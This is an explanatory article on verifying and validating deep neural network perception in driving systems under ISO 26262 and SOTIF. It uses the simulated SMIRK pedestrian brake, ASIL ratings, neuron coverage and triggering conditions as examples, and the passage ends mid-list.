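# Verifying and validating deep neural networks in safety-critical driving systems under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

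## What are the systems, and what do the two standards cover?

Verifying and validating a driving system means showing, by analysis and testing, that it is safe enough for the road. This is harder when part of the system is a deep neural network (DNN), a mathematical function with many layers whose parameters are set by training. Engineers collect labelled images and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the labels, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review written with Swedish vehicle makers, reports that a state-of-the-art network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, none of which means much to a human reader.

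In cars, DNNs mostly do perception, turning sensor data, mainly camera images, into detected objects, lanes and distances. Other software then decides whether to brake or steer. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provide the framework for most safety work on these systems. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (short for "safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough.

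### A pedestrian emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a small open-source system whose parts are easy to see. It performs emergency braking for pedestrians on rural roads. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle, but its layout follows an established reference design.

A radar detects and tracks objects ahead of the car. For each object on a collision course, the software computes the time to collision (TTC), which is the time until impact if the car and the object keep their present motion. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing 60 metres ahead has a TTC of four seconds, which is SMIRK's threshold. Below this threshold, a DNN uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a person. It processes at least ten images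 a second, or about forty in the four seconds before impact. A further check rejects out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. If a pedestrian detection passes this check, the braking module applies full braking power.

When the car brakes, it slows and its nose dips, which changes the camera's next picture. Each output of the software therefore alters its next input. This loop makes the car a cyber-physical system, which the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's page *Cyber-Physical Systems* describes as an integration of computation, networking and physical processes, with feedback running both ways. A wrong label in a program that sorts photographs does not affect the next photograph, but a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres if its software misses a pedestrian for half a second, and every later image is taken from closer to the pedestrian.

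Such a brake can fail to activate for a person, which Borg and colleagues call a missed pedestrian, or activate without need, which they call ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but its controllability as high too, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. If engineers lower the confidence score at which the DNN reports a person, missed pedestrians become rarer but ghost braking becomes more common.

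### Who drives, where, and in what situation

SMIRK belongs to the advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), where a human stays responsible for driving. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active. In the text of the SOTIF standard, ISO (2022) sets out the usual six levels, which it takes from the engineering society SAE:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
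|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance corresponds to Levels 1 and 2, and automated driving to Levels 3 to 5. SMIRK's developers place it at Level 1. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety evidence, because at Level 2 and below the developer may count on an attentive driver to catch some of the system's errors. But even in an assistance system, the driver cannot catch every error, as ghost braking shows.

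The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, light, time of day and the state of the vehicle, such as its sensing capability. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the ODD is the developer's declaration and doesn't guarantee that the system works everywhere within it. The ODD also determines how much must be tested, and SMIRK's developers deliberately kept theirs very small. If a driver switches on a motorway function in town, outside its ODD, ISO classes that as misuse, but under SOTIF the developer is still responsible for addressing misuse they could reasonably foresee.

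Within an ODD, the unit of testing is the scenario. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the people and vehicles on it and the surrounding conditions. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, including the actions and events that lead from one to the next. "Pedestrian, dusk, wet road" describes a scene. In a scenario based on it, the ego vehicle (the one that carries the system under test) might approach at 60 km/h while a man steps out from behind a parked van, stops halfway across and turns back. Because the scenario includes timing, it can test whether the system brakes at the right moment. According to ISO, a complete and correct scene exists only in simulation. On a real road, the car's sensors and the human driver each have a partial and possibly mistaken version of it.

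### Testing with the loop open or closed

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to test a DNN. In offline, or open-loop, testing, the DNN runs on its own with recorded or generated inputs that its outputs cannot change. In online, or closed-loop, testing, the DNN runs inside the system, and its outputs affect the surroundings that produce its next input.

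Their own subjects were DNNs of a different design from SMIRK's. These take in camera images and put out a steering angle directly, with no separate list of detected objects in between. Offline, the test compares each predicted angle θ̂ᵢ with the correct angle θᵢ and averages the gaps over n images:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

where MAE stands for mean absolute error. Online, the simulator renders an image, the DNN returns an angle, the simulated car moves accordingly, and the simulator renders the next image from wherever the car now is. At the end of the run the testers take the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane, and a distance of 1.5 metres or more counts as a safety violation.

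Offline tests reveal errors in the DNN's predictions, while online tests show how the vehicle behaves, such as whether it leaves the lane or stops short of a pedestrian. For an emergency brake, an offline test can measure the share of images in which the DNN detected the pedestrian, but only an online test can show whether the vehicle stops. Ul Haq and colleagues found that most published techniques for testing DNNs were nonetheless designed for offline use or evaluated only offline, partly because public image datasets make such tests easy to run. Online tests need a working environment around the DNN, usually a simulator, because real vehicles are expensive, slow and often dangerous to test with.

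### Verification, validation and the V-model

Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements are enough for safety in real use. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake when, and only when, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues broke this down into numerical requirements for the DNN, including 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and a miss rate of no more than 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the DNN may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

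Checking those numbers against a test set is verification. It doesn't show whether a car that only just meets them will stop in time, or whether the requirements include detecting a person pushing a bicycle or lying on the road. A system can pass every test derived from its requirements and still hit someone in a situation the requirements don't cover.

In SOTIF work, as Borg and colleagues explain, verification covers the hazardous scenarios the developer already knows about, while validation involves searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely a car is to meet them. The developer adds any that turn up to the known list. Usage elsewhere varies, and some DNN researchers use "verification" mainly for mathematical proof.

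The V-model arranges all this into a development process. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, names it as the reference for the whole series. According to the software company itemis, engineers work down the left side of the V, refining safety goals step by step into technical requirements and an architecture. They then work up the right side, integrating the parts and testing at each stage that the product fulfils the matching requirement, with a documented trail from every goal to its test cases. For the emergency brake, the left side runs from "do not hit pedestrians" down to the 93% figure, and the right side runs from tests of the DNN alone up to simulated drives of the complete system. At the bottom of the V, where a programmer would normally turn a requirement into code, engineers train the DNN instead.

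### What each standard covers

ISO first published ISO 26262 in 2011, for passenger cars up to 3,500 kilograms. The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles. The standard covers functional safety, which here means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, including software. Malfunctions may come from random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that wears out, or from systematic failures, such as a coding mistake that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. A rating from A to D, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard does not cover how well a system performs its task when nothing has failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) states that it does not address "nominal performance".

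ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in what the developer specified or in what the system can technically do, such as an unusual road sign missing from the specification or a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a particular circumstance on the road that turns such a gap into dangerous behaviour. The standard came out as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022, when its scope was widened to every level of driving automation.

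The same accident can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. Suppose the DNN detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and the computer stores the position, but a faulty memory cell flips one bit of the stored number. The braking module then reads a position well off the road, and the car drives on. ISO 26262 covers this case because the hardware malfunctioned. SOTIF covers the case where every circuit is sound and the program runs as built, but glare from low sun obscures the pedestrian's outline, the DNN's confidence score stays under the threshold, and the car drives on.

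The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A classic defence against hardware faults is to run two processors in lockstep and compare their outputs at every cycle, an arrangement that ISO 26262's vocabulary uses as an illustration. This would probably expose a flipped bit inside one of the processors. It would not expose a failure to detect a person because of glare, since two working processors that run the same DNN on the same washed-out image will produce the same wrong output.

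The border between the two standards is not always clear. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262. It answers that they need their own measures because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. This reason is more practical than logical, but it is sound, because a developer can follow ISO 26262 completely and still deliver a flawless implementation of an inadequate detector. ISO therefore calls functional safety and SOTIF complementary. Strictly speaking, SOTIF is an addition to functional safety, although people in the industry often speak of it as a branch.

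ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does not cover deliberate attacks. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers those that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses. ISO 21448 also excludes injuries from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar's laser beam, and long-established functions like airbags, for which trusted test methods exist. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components built with machine learning. Both standards are being revised. The comment period on a second working draft of ISO 26262 Part 1 closed in March 2026, and work on a draft of the revised ISO 21448 began that July, so the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remain in force.

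ISO's table of hazard sources assigns the vehicle's surroundings, including weather and electromagnetic interference, to ISO 26262, SOTIF and several other standards. ISO 26262 applies when damp corrodes a connector until the camera signal drops out, while SOTIF applies when fog hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Most of the explicit demands for testing across environmental conditions also come from SOTIF. ISO lists poor robustness to changing sensor inputs and diverse environments among the typical causes of SOTIF hazards, and says such causes are especially relevant to machine learning. It suggests measures including simulation, test-track driving, long-term road trials, tests that deliberately introduce potential triggering conditions, and monitoring of incidents once customers have the car.

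## What does ISO 26262 ask of software, and where do neural networks not fit?

Under ISO 26262, developers derive software requirements in several steps, starting from possible injuries. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), they take a vehicle function, such as pedestrian emergency braking, and work out what could happen on the road if its electronics malfunctioned. For each hazard they write a safety goal, a top-level requirement meant to prevent or reduce the harm, and rate it with an ASIL from A to D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers then refine the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally requirements on particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, and engineers test the result at each level.

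One such chain for an emergency brake might start from the hazard that the car brakes hard with nothing in front of it. The safety goal would be to prevent full braking without a confirmed obstacle. A technical requirement could make the braking module ignore any command that lacks a matching radar track, and a software requirement could limit the age of that track to 100 milliseconds. A programmer can implement this limit, and a tester can supply a track 101 milliseconds old and check that the car does not brake. Implementing and testing become difficult when a requirement in the chain is to "recognise pedestrians".

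### Rating a missed pedestrian and ghost braking

The ASIL combines ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, but not how often the electronics fail. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. E1 covers very rare situations, E3 those that take up 1% to 10% of driving time, and E4 those that take up more than 10%. Controllability describes whether the driver or other people on the road could still avoid the harm. At least 99% of them could at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

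ISO gives the result in a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. In the example below, the severity ratings and the attentive driver's controllability follow the judgements of the developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, while the exposure ratings are assumptions.

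| Hazard | Who can prevent the harm | S | E | C | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | An attentive driver | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Missed pedestrian | A driver who has stopped watching closely | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Missed pedestrian | Nobody in the car (automated driving) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Ghost braking | At best, the driver behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

The rating for a missed pedestrian rises from ASIL A to ASIL C when there is no driver, although the camera, the DNN and the road are the same. If an assistance system fails to brake, an attentive driver is in roughly the same situation as in a car without the system. Ghost braking is rated ASIL D with or without a driver, because nobody in the car can undo full braking in time. Under these ratings, developers of an assistance system face more pressure to prevent needless braking than to prevent missed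 pedestrians. The easiest way to reduce needless braking is to raise the DNN's confidence threshold, which makes it miss more pedestrians.

The C1 rating depends on how people behave, which can change once they own the car. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that drivers who overestimate an assistance system stop monitoring it, and that automation can erode their skill. They add that this can cause harm without any malfunction or misuse, which puts it outside the standard's definition of a hazard, and they recommend widening that definition.

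An ASIL applies to a safety goal and the requirements under it, so "an ASIL D camera" means little unless the speaker names the hazard. In *Evolution of Functional Safety*, slides from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, Ward (2025) complains that people too readily use the term "ASIL" without its context, and that some visibly treat the standard as a box-ticking exercise, although it is a process framework.

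Weather enters the HARA as part of the operating situation. Rain affects exposure, which depends on the share of driving time spent on wet roads, and ice affects controllability, because a driver needs longer to stop. A developer could lower the ASIL by defining situations very narrowly. For example, a person crossing at dusk, in fog, on wet leaves is so rare a situation that it would rate E1. The standard forbids choosing a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately.

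Weather is considered again at the end of development. Part 4 of the standard, as ISO outlines it, covers integration testing of the complete function and then safety validation, where developers check the safety goals on the vehicle under conditions they have specified. In both places, the concern is a malfunction in bad weather.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Salay and Czarnecki summarise ISO 26262's approach to software as the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. The standard sets no permitted failure rate for software. Part 6, whose 2018 edition was confirmed in 2024, defines the required rigour through a series of phases, from software safety requirements through architecture and unit design to unit verification, integration and testing of the finished software (ISO, 2018). Within these phases,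 tables rate methods as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. For example, the first edition highly recommended graceful degradation, which means giving up functions in stages when something fails, at ASIL C and D, but highly recommended independent parallel redundancy only at D.

The principle is reasonable for ordinary code, where failures come from human mistakes that reviewers can find. But a DNN that misses one pedestrian in twenty may contain no mistake that a reviewer could identify.

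Salay and colleagues checked how much of Part 6 still applies when a component is learned rather than programmed. They counted 75 software techniques in the first edition, published in 2011. Of these, 34 are for units, the smallest pieces of software that engineers develop and test separately. About 40% of the 34 do not apply to a learned component. For instance, a trained network has no counterpart to the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. Some, including tests at the boundary values of an input, carry over unchanged because they treat the unit as a black box. The highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

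A count of techniques gives a naming convention the same weight as a requirements review. Salay and Czarnecki's later report is more informative because it separates two causes of the mismatch. It covers 83 methods, and the eight coding guidelines on its list account for the difference from the earlier total. For each ASIL *a*, the report calculates the weighted share of methods that remain usable under a given condition:

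S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the condition and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results are as follows, with "verification" here meaning reviews and analyses, as distinct from running tests:

| What the developers have | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
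|---|---|---|
| An implementation people can read, but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an implementation nobody can read | 26% | 97% |

A DNN-based pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. Black-box testing still works well if there is something to test against, so the lack of a complete specification is a more serious problem for testing than the unreadable implementation.

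### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

The left side of the V-model depends on engineers being able to specify a component completely and check each refinement against the level above. Salay and colleagues, building on a 2012 analysis by Spanfelner and colleagues, argue that a training set cannot replace that specification. The rule "brake if time to collision is under four seconds" covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, including ones nobody thought about. A set of ten thousand labelled photographs specifies the correct output only for those photographs, which may include few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. Training does not count as verification either, because the algorithm adjusts the DNN until it fits those same examples.

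Engineers can fix some of these problems. They can trace even an abstract requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard. They can also write requirements for the data, such as which distances, postures and lighting it must include, and check the collected images against them. Completeness still cannot be achieved, but Salay and colleagues note that testers of ordinary software also settle for measures of coverage.

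The harder objection is that rules may never fully define "pedestrian". A rule that covers a walking adult may miss a child crouching over a ball or someone carrying a mattress, and a rule broad enough to include them may also include a statue. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules only partly define such categories and that people also need examples. If so, replacing the DNN with hand-written code would not close the gap, because the gap comes from the task. They conclude that perception may require machine learning, and that the standard should relax its requirement for a complete specification there but keep it for functions that engineers can fully specify.

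End-to-end networks, such as the steering DNNs that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, have no distinct lane detector or path planner to examine. This is a separate problem because ISO 26262 depends on breaking a system into units, small parts with defined functions. Even if researchers found a region of the network that behaved like a lane detector, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it. Salay and colleagues therefore advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end designs. Retraining is also a problem for smaller DNNs. It can produce very different parameters each time, so developers cannot simply reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

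Their proposed repairs for perception components include:

- partial specifications, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet (2.7 metres)
- written requirements and coverage measures for training data
- fault-tolerant designs, such as several recognisers trained on different data, or a "safety envelope" of actions known to be safe, to which the DNN's choices are restricted
- requirements that state the intent of a technique, such as making the implementation clear to a reader, instead of prescribing a rule about variable names

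The height rule shows the limits of partial specification. It prevents some false detections, and therefore some ghost braking, but it cannot help the system detect a person it has missed. Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could reduce the error rate enough for high ASILs, so they wanted fault tolerance to be mandatory.

### What Swedish practitioners could not settle

For their 2018 review, Borg and colleagues discussed the same issues in six workshops with Swedish industry partners, including car and truck makers. The participants could not tell from ISO 26262 whether a DNN is a software unit or a larger component, or which accuracy measures to use as requirements. They also asked whether they could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, for which the standard does set numerical targets.

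That would give the DNN an error budget, but one far smaller than the number of misses its requirements allow. The target for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. SMIRK's DNN processes at least 36,000 images an hour, and its requirements allow a 7% miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres. If a pedestrian were always in that range, 2,520 misses an hour would be acceptable. Most of these would be harmless, because another image arrives a tenth of a second later. But the hardware targets also assume that failures occur at random, whereas a DNN that misses someone against a bright sky will probably miss them in the next image too.

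The team also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them in the car industry. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations saw verification and validation of machine learning as particularly hard, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The researchers recruited people through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be a machine-learning expert, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion at the time.

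Borg and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion than Salay's group. They saw no quick way to adapt ISO 26262 to DNNs and expected that closing the gap would require new standards. ISO has since pursued both routes, revising ISO 26262 and developing a separate specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. The specification, published in December 2024, covers machine learning in general without going into the details of DNNs.

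### Code coverage and neuron coverage

The workshops also raised the question of what complete test coverage means for a DNN. Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. Part 6 lists three forms for software units, all of which reveal code whose behaviour nobody has observed. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage, highly recommended at ASIL D, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

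In a DNN the code consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and a single photograph of an empty road runs nearly all of it. What the network does with a pedestrian depends on the parameters, which code coverage ignores. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed counting neurons, the small units in each layer that each compute one number. For a test set T and a threshold t:

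neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

Experiments have gone against the analogy. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took algorithms that alter images to fool a DNN and modified them to increase neuron coverage as well. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images and pushed the DNN's answers towards particular classes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison and extended it to a larger network and sharper images. Test generators guided by coverage again did worse than generators that calculate which changes to an image most affect the output.

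A likely reason is that a branch in a program often corresponds to a case the programmer had in mind, while a neuron usually contributes to many different outputs, so activating it once in a test reveals little about when it matters. Very low neuron coverage might still indicate that a test set is narrow, but high coverage is poor evidence that a detector is safe.

### Where the standard does fit

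ISO 26262 suits the hardware that runs a DNN much better than it suits the learned function. Like any other chip, the accelerator that performs a DNN's multiplications can wear out or have a bit flipped by radiation. Under Part 5, as ISO describes it, developers evaluate the hardware design and the chance that random failures will violate a safety goal, which they can do without defining what a pedestrian is.

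The effect of a fault depends heavily on where it occurs. If a parameter of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, a negligible amount. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate everything the layer computes. Engineers study these effects by deliberately corrupting values and watching the output, which is called fault injection. Salay and colleagues found it to be one of the techniques that apply directly to neural networks.

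In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) injected errors into the parameters of YOLOP, a DNN that detects objects, drivable road and lane lines in a single pass. Munir mainly added random noise of controlled strength in five patterns, from a single point to a whole row or a "shattered glass" spread, but the injection tool could also flip individual bits. Each pattern had 204,000 possible configurations. Munir ran 385 per pattern, enough to estimate the share of failures to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and compared each output with that of the undamaged network.

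Row and shattered-glass errors corrupted the DNN's output much more than single-point errors did. Lane lines were affected most, and the confidence scores of detected objects were affected less. The errors tended to distort shapes and positions without removing detections, so a check that only confirms the DNN still reports objects could miss the distortion. The tests were offline, so they do not show how often a corrupted lane line would steer a moving car out of its lane. The rates also assume a fault is already present, so a safety analysis would have to combine them with the probability that the chip develops such a fault.

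The standard also fits the programmed code around the network. In SMIRK, that includes the code that calculates time to collision, compares the confidence score with its threshold and commands the brakes. Engineers can specify, read and test all of it under Part 6. The same applies to the software that executes the DNN. Salay and colleagues would class a random change in a neuron's connections while the car is running as a conventional fault in the underlying software.

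### The third edition

The revision of ISO 26262 has reached formal drafts. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, and opened one on the Part 10 guidelines the same day. BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, lists Parts 7 and 9 as open for public comment from that date, and gives 7 December as the deadline for comments on Part 3, which covers the HARA. The draft of Part 3 is titled "Product development at the item level", replacing the 2018 title, "Concept phase". An "item" is the function or system under analysis, such as braking, and Ward asks how engineers should draw its boundaries now that central computers run many functions at once.

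Part 6 is the important volume for DNNs. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported a plan to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to extend an annex to cover how developers configure learned components. *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives October 2024 as the start of the Part 6 revision and lists the revision as a working draft, which comes before the ballots. Ward expects the new edition to be published in the last quarter of 2027, though that date may change.

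The drafts of Parts 8 and 10 still exclude nominal performance, so even a thorough revision of Part 6 would leave SOTIF to cover the central gap. The drafts also exempt systems already under development when the new edition appears, so cars designed under the 2018 rules will probably still be reaching the market after 2027.

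## What does SOTIF require when nothing has broken?

A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 starts from a malfunction and works out its consequences. SOTIF has no malfunction to start from, so ISO describes another route to harm, which leads from a weakness already in the system when it leaves the factory to an injury.

### From low sun to an injury

A functional insufficiency is a weakness that has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The affected part of the system then produces a wrong output, which ISO (2022) calls an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted paths as examples. A wrong output can make the whole vehicle behave hazardously, which leads to harm if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

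| Link | Low sun behind a pedestrian | What the developer would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The DNN is poor at detecting people who appear as dark outlines against a bright sky | How fast detection worsens as contrast falls, and whether the camera, the training data or a missing requirement is to blame |
| Triggering condition | The sun stands just above the road, directly behind someone crossing | Which sun angles, clouds and road surfaces activate the weakness, and how often cars meet them with a person ahead |
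| Output insufficiency | The confidence score stays below the threshold, so the DNN reports nobody | How many images in a row the DNN gets wrong |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes late or not at all | How late a detection can come and still leave room to stop, and whether another sensor can start the braking |
| Harm | The car hits the person | The impact speed, and whether the driver or the pedestrian could still have prevented the collision |

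The chain of events from a DNN's error to harm can stop at any step. In a car travelling at 15 m/s, SMIRK's DNN receives about forty images of a pedestrian standing 60 metres ahead. On a dry road, where the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop. The DNN could therefore miss the pedestrian in the first 26 images, leaving 20 metres, and the car could still stop in time. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres, so even if it braked immediately with 20 metres left, it would hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

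Whether a DNN's weakness causes a hazard also depends on the system's design. SMIRK's radar can track a pedestrian in low sun, but the car brakes only if the DNN confirms a person, so the DNN's weakness alone is enough to cause the hazard. ISO calls this a single-point functional insufficiency. If a radar track could trigger braking by itself at close range, both the radar and the DNN would have to miss a person for the car not to brake, but false radar echoes would cause more ghost braking.

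Low sun also dazzles the driver, who is supposed to be the backup. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises ISO's worked example for leaving out such dependencies. The example multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour by several probabilities, including the chance that people fail to regain control, but each probability should be conditional on all the events before it. A developer who measured drivers' reactions in ordinary daylight would underestimate the risk in low sun.

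In the low-sun case, the insufficiency may be in the specification, if nobody required the system to detect people against the sun, or in the performance of the camera and DNN. A safeguard can also be an insufficient specification. In the preliminary 2019 version of the standard, ISO describes an algorithm that detects a skateboarder as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. The nine-foot height limit that Salay and colleagues propose is the same type of rule, though probably safer.

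Misuse adds a second chain of causes. In one of ISO's examples, a Level 2 motorway system steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect the inattention. Harm then requires two insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition, as well as the inattentive driver.

The definitions behind the chain are partly circular. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of a hazard, a triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency depend on that term. They suggest starting from harm and defining each earlier link by what it can lead to. Developers would still have to decide for themselves whether braking half a second late is hazardous before they could count instances of hazardous behaviour.

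### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A person crossing at noon, whom the braking system detects reliably, is a known, non-hazardous scenario. A person crossing in front of a low sun becomes a known hazardous scenario once testers have seen the DNN fail there. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult ones, and probably included electric scooters for detectors trained before scooters became common. ISO's 2019 text lists the fourth area, unknown non-hazardous scenarios, only for completeness.

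Testers verify the brake against known hazardous scenarios, such as low sun, by recreating them in simulation or on a track and checking that the system behaves as expected. In 2019 ISO also suggested testing sensors in cold and damp conditions and in varied light and visibility. During validation, testers search for unknown hazardous scenarios using long-term drives, test fleets, randomised inputs and deliberately chosen rare cases. Each scenario they find stays in the known hazardous area until developers improve the function or restrict its use enough to remove the hazard, so a good search can enlarge that area for a while.

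*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the overall goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios. That number can mislead, because a tester can count "low sun" as one scenario or a hundred. The better measure is how likely a car is to meet a hazardous scenario and how severe the harm would be. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) comes closer to this measure by saying that developers shrink the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains.

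### Once round the process

ISO's 2019 text uses a radar-based emergency brake to show how the steps connect. Developers first specify the function, its uses, the conditions it should work in and its known limitations. In the risk analysis, they ask what could happen if the function behaved badly. In this example, the hazard is needless braking in heavy traffic, and the harm is a rear-end collision.

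SOTIF assigns no ASIL at this point. Developers only judge whether severity and controllability are above zero, meaning someone could be hurt and people could not generally prevent it. If both are above zero, the hazard needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. Putze and colleagues see this as a step backwards from ISO 26262, because SOTIF drops exposure from the evaluation and reduces the other two ratings to yes or no, with no explanation of why that is enough.

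The coarse test does have the advantage that a hazard cannot be dismissed for being rare. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, examined a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM, the category below ASIL A. Their SOTIF analysis rated both severity and controllability at 2, so the hazard still needed an assessment of the remaining risk. They warn that some people wrongly assume a QM component needs no SOTIF analysis.

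Engineers next look for triggering conditions. They can start from a known limitation and look for scenarios that would expose it, or start from the surroundings and ask how each condition would affect the system. For the radar brake, they identified manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans, which can return an echo that resembles an obstacle's. A more formal method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts model the driver, software and vehicle as a control system and look for ways that control could become unsafe. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) reports an STPA that produced 103 causal scenarios, of which 55 could involve triggering conditions. Most of the others came from faults in control units or networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

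If the system's response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, developers modify the function. They can improve a sensor or algorithm, restrict what the function may do, hand control to the driver, or make misuse less likely. In ISO's example for the radar brake, developers limit how hard or how long the car may brake, which makes needless braking less dangerous. This limit presumably also makes the brake less effective when the obstacle is real.

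Narrowing the ODD is another way to restrict a function. A developer could exclude low sun from the conditions in which the pedestrian brake operates, and the missed detections would no longer count as failures within the ODD. But the pedestrian would be no safer, and a dazzled driver would lose the assistance when it might help most. The car also has to recognise that it has left its ODD, and this perception task has insufficiencies of its own. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, the hazard arises because the perception system wrongly judges a road to be suitable for hands-off driving. ISO's 2019 text also includes a less drastic option, in which the function continues with restricted authority when the afternoon sun blinds the camera, using radar and other sensors.

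After the modification, the developers in ISO's example verify the brake against the known triggering conditions and find that it still reacts to a moving drinks can. They accept the risk because they assume that such a can will very rarely appear in front of a car. They then validate the brake with an endurance run, a long test drive on routes representative of the market where the car will be sold.

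The 2019 text gives three possible release decisions:

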